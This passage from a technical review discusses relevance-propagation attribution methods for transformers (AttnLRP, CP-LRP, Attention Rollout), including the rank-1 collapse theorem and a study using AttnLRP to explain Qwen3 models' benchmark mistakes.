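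Removing single words is a debatable standard, however, because if a review has two words of praise, removing either may change little while the other remains. You and colleagues also removed words cumulatively, as Achtibat and colleagues did. In this test, the single-word scores did much worse on the longer reviews (3.14) than AttnLRP (6.36) or CP-LRP (6.75).

Their other objection doesn't depend on this standard. AttnLRP can give different scores to the same product, depending on the order of multiplication. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24:

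| Calculation | Relevance of the three inputs |
|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | (6, 6, 12) |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | (12, 6, 6) |
| All three at once | (8, 8, 8) |

The last row follows from AttnLRP's own rule for a product of several factors. To see whether this matters in a trained model, You et al. built a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax, so they could regroup the matrix products without changing the function. The AttnLRP scores for the two groupings had a correlation of 0.79. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is there.

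### Where the rank-1 theorem can apply

The rank-1 theorem needs propagation matrices without negative entries. Most of the rules for transformers do not meet this condition:

| Operation | Rule | Signs of the matrix entries |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layers in language models | LRP-ε | both |
| Dense layers in vision transformers | LRP-γ | both, but mainly positive for large γ |
| From attention output to values | in proportion to $A_{ji}v_i$ | both, since values can be negative |
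| Softmax | AttnLRP | both |
| Subtracting the mean in layer normalization | LRP-ε | both |
| Dividing by a constant | relevance passes unchanged | non-negative, but no mixing |
| Matrix products in an older variant by Elena Voita and colleagues | z+ rule | non-negative |

The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a collapse in a language model that uses LRP-ε throughout. Products of matrices with mixed signs can also collapse if a network is much deeper than it is wide, but language models are usually far wider than they are deep. BERT-base, for example, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

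Vision transformers are a more doubtful case. Achtibat and colleagues use a two-sided version of LRP-γ, which strengthens positive contributions when a neuron's total is positive and negative contributions when the total is negative. This avoids the division by zero that can occur in the usual version. With contributions of 1 and −1.5 and γ = 0.5, the usual denominator is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. The two-sided denominator is −0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −1.25, which gives fractions of −0.8 and 1.8. The change might also help with the unstable averages that Binder and colleagues found for LRP-γ on a Swin transformer. But as γ grows, the negative fractions in the two-sided version shrink towards zero, leaving only non-negative ones, as in the z+ rule. How close a vision transformer comes to collapse should therefore depend on γ, which users have to tune for each model and dataset.

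The dense layers process each token separately, so they can't move relevance from one token to another. A non-negative rule in these layers would first remove differences in how relevance is distributed within a token. Relevance mixes between tokens only through attention, and skip connections slow this mixing.

The theorem applies more directly to Attention Rollout, an older method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. These matrices are non-negative and each row sums to 1. In a language model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself. If the second token always divides its attention equally between the two, then

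$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}^5 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.969 & 0.031 \end{pmatrix},$$

so after five layers nearly all the weight lies on the first token, whatever the text says. Rollout adds an identity matrix for the skip connections, which slows this process. It also gives the same map for every possible output, because the output never enters the calculation.

CP-LRP uses the same attention matrices but combines them with signed values and weights. A token can count for one output and against another, even if both outputs depend on the same tokens through the same heads. So the averaging in attention doesn't by itself make the maps insensitive to the output.

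These expectations are theoretical. None of the studies of transformer LRP described here seems to report cosine similarity convergence or a parameter randomization test for a language model, so there are few measurements of whether LRP maps of language models depend on the upper layers. Propagating random relevance vectors through a trained model would test this with little compute. Repeating the test for several values of γ would settle the case of vision transformers, which is more doubtful.

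### Explaining the failures of language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to mistakes that language models make on ordinary benchmarks. They used small models from the Qwen3 family and four benchmarks: instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), programming (EvalPlus) and long tasks with tools (GAIA2).

For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong. Four language models proposed a token and people checked the proposals. Tan and colleagues then chose an alternative token that would have put the model back on the right track. AttnLRP explains the difference between the two logits,

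$$\Delta\ell = h \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}}),$$

where $h$ is the model's last hidden vector and $u$ is the output weight vector of each token. Tokens with positive relevance favoured the mistake, and tokens with negative relevance favoured the alternative. Unlike the contrastive methods for images, this one uses signed rules all the way down, so the contrast doesn't have to pass through a product of non-negative matrices.

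Only 17% of failures on GAIA2, 20% on EvalPlus, 21% on IFEval and 41% on MATH yielded a usable pair of tokens. The most common obstacle was that no single replacement token would have corrected the answer. Tan and colleagues also required a logit difference above 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one.

Among the usable cases, the map of the input was enough to explain most failures on every benchmark except MATH. In one example, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, but the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" had negative relevance in a larger model's map but not in the smallest model's. Neglect of a relevant token was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

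When the input map did not help, Tan and colleagues traced relevance between the hidden vectors of successive layers. In a detailed analysis of 57 cases from three benchmarks, the input map alone did not explain 23. (The percentages above imply about 145 usable cases for these benchmarks, and it is unclear why the two counts differ.) Tracing the layers explained some of the 23, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. For example, one model correctly wrote that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4 and then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit, and a map of the relevant words can't show how the model calculated the power.

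Deciding whether a map "explains" a failure also required human judgement. Two annotators agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before discussing their criteria, and on 88% of the programming cases afterwards. The maps leave out the special tokens that mark the start of a text because these often receive very large relevances, but in one mathematical failure the start token was the main source of the preference for the wrong answer.

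A masking test gives firmer evidence. On 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong answer. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. Both LRP methods found influential tokens more efficiently than the gradient did, but the test had no random baseline and didn't require the model to switch to the right answer.

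The comparison of model sizes is harder to interpret. As the models grew, the instruction, the question and the partial answer all received more negative relevance, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence of real improvement. But when a larger model prefers the right token, $\Delta\ell$ is negative, so the scores that decompose it will tend to be negative too. How the relevance divides among the three parts is more informative than its overall sign.

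Tan and colleagues also replaced the alternative token in 12 cases. On average, 7.5 of the 10 tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. They interpret this as stability, and some overlap is expected because the wrong token did not change. But a method insensitive to the output would also produce a large overlap. Explaining two unrelated pairs of output tokens for the same text would help distinguish the two.
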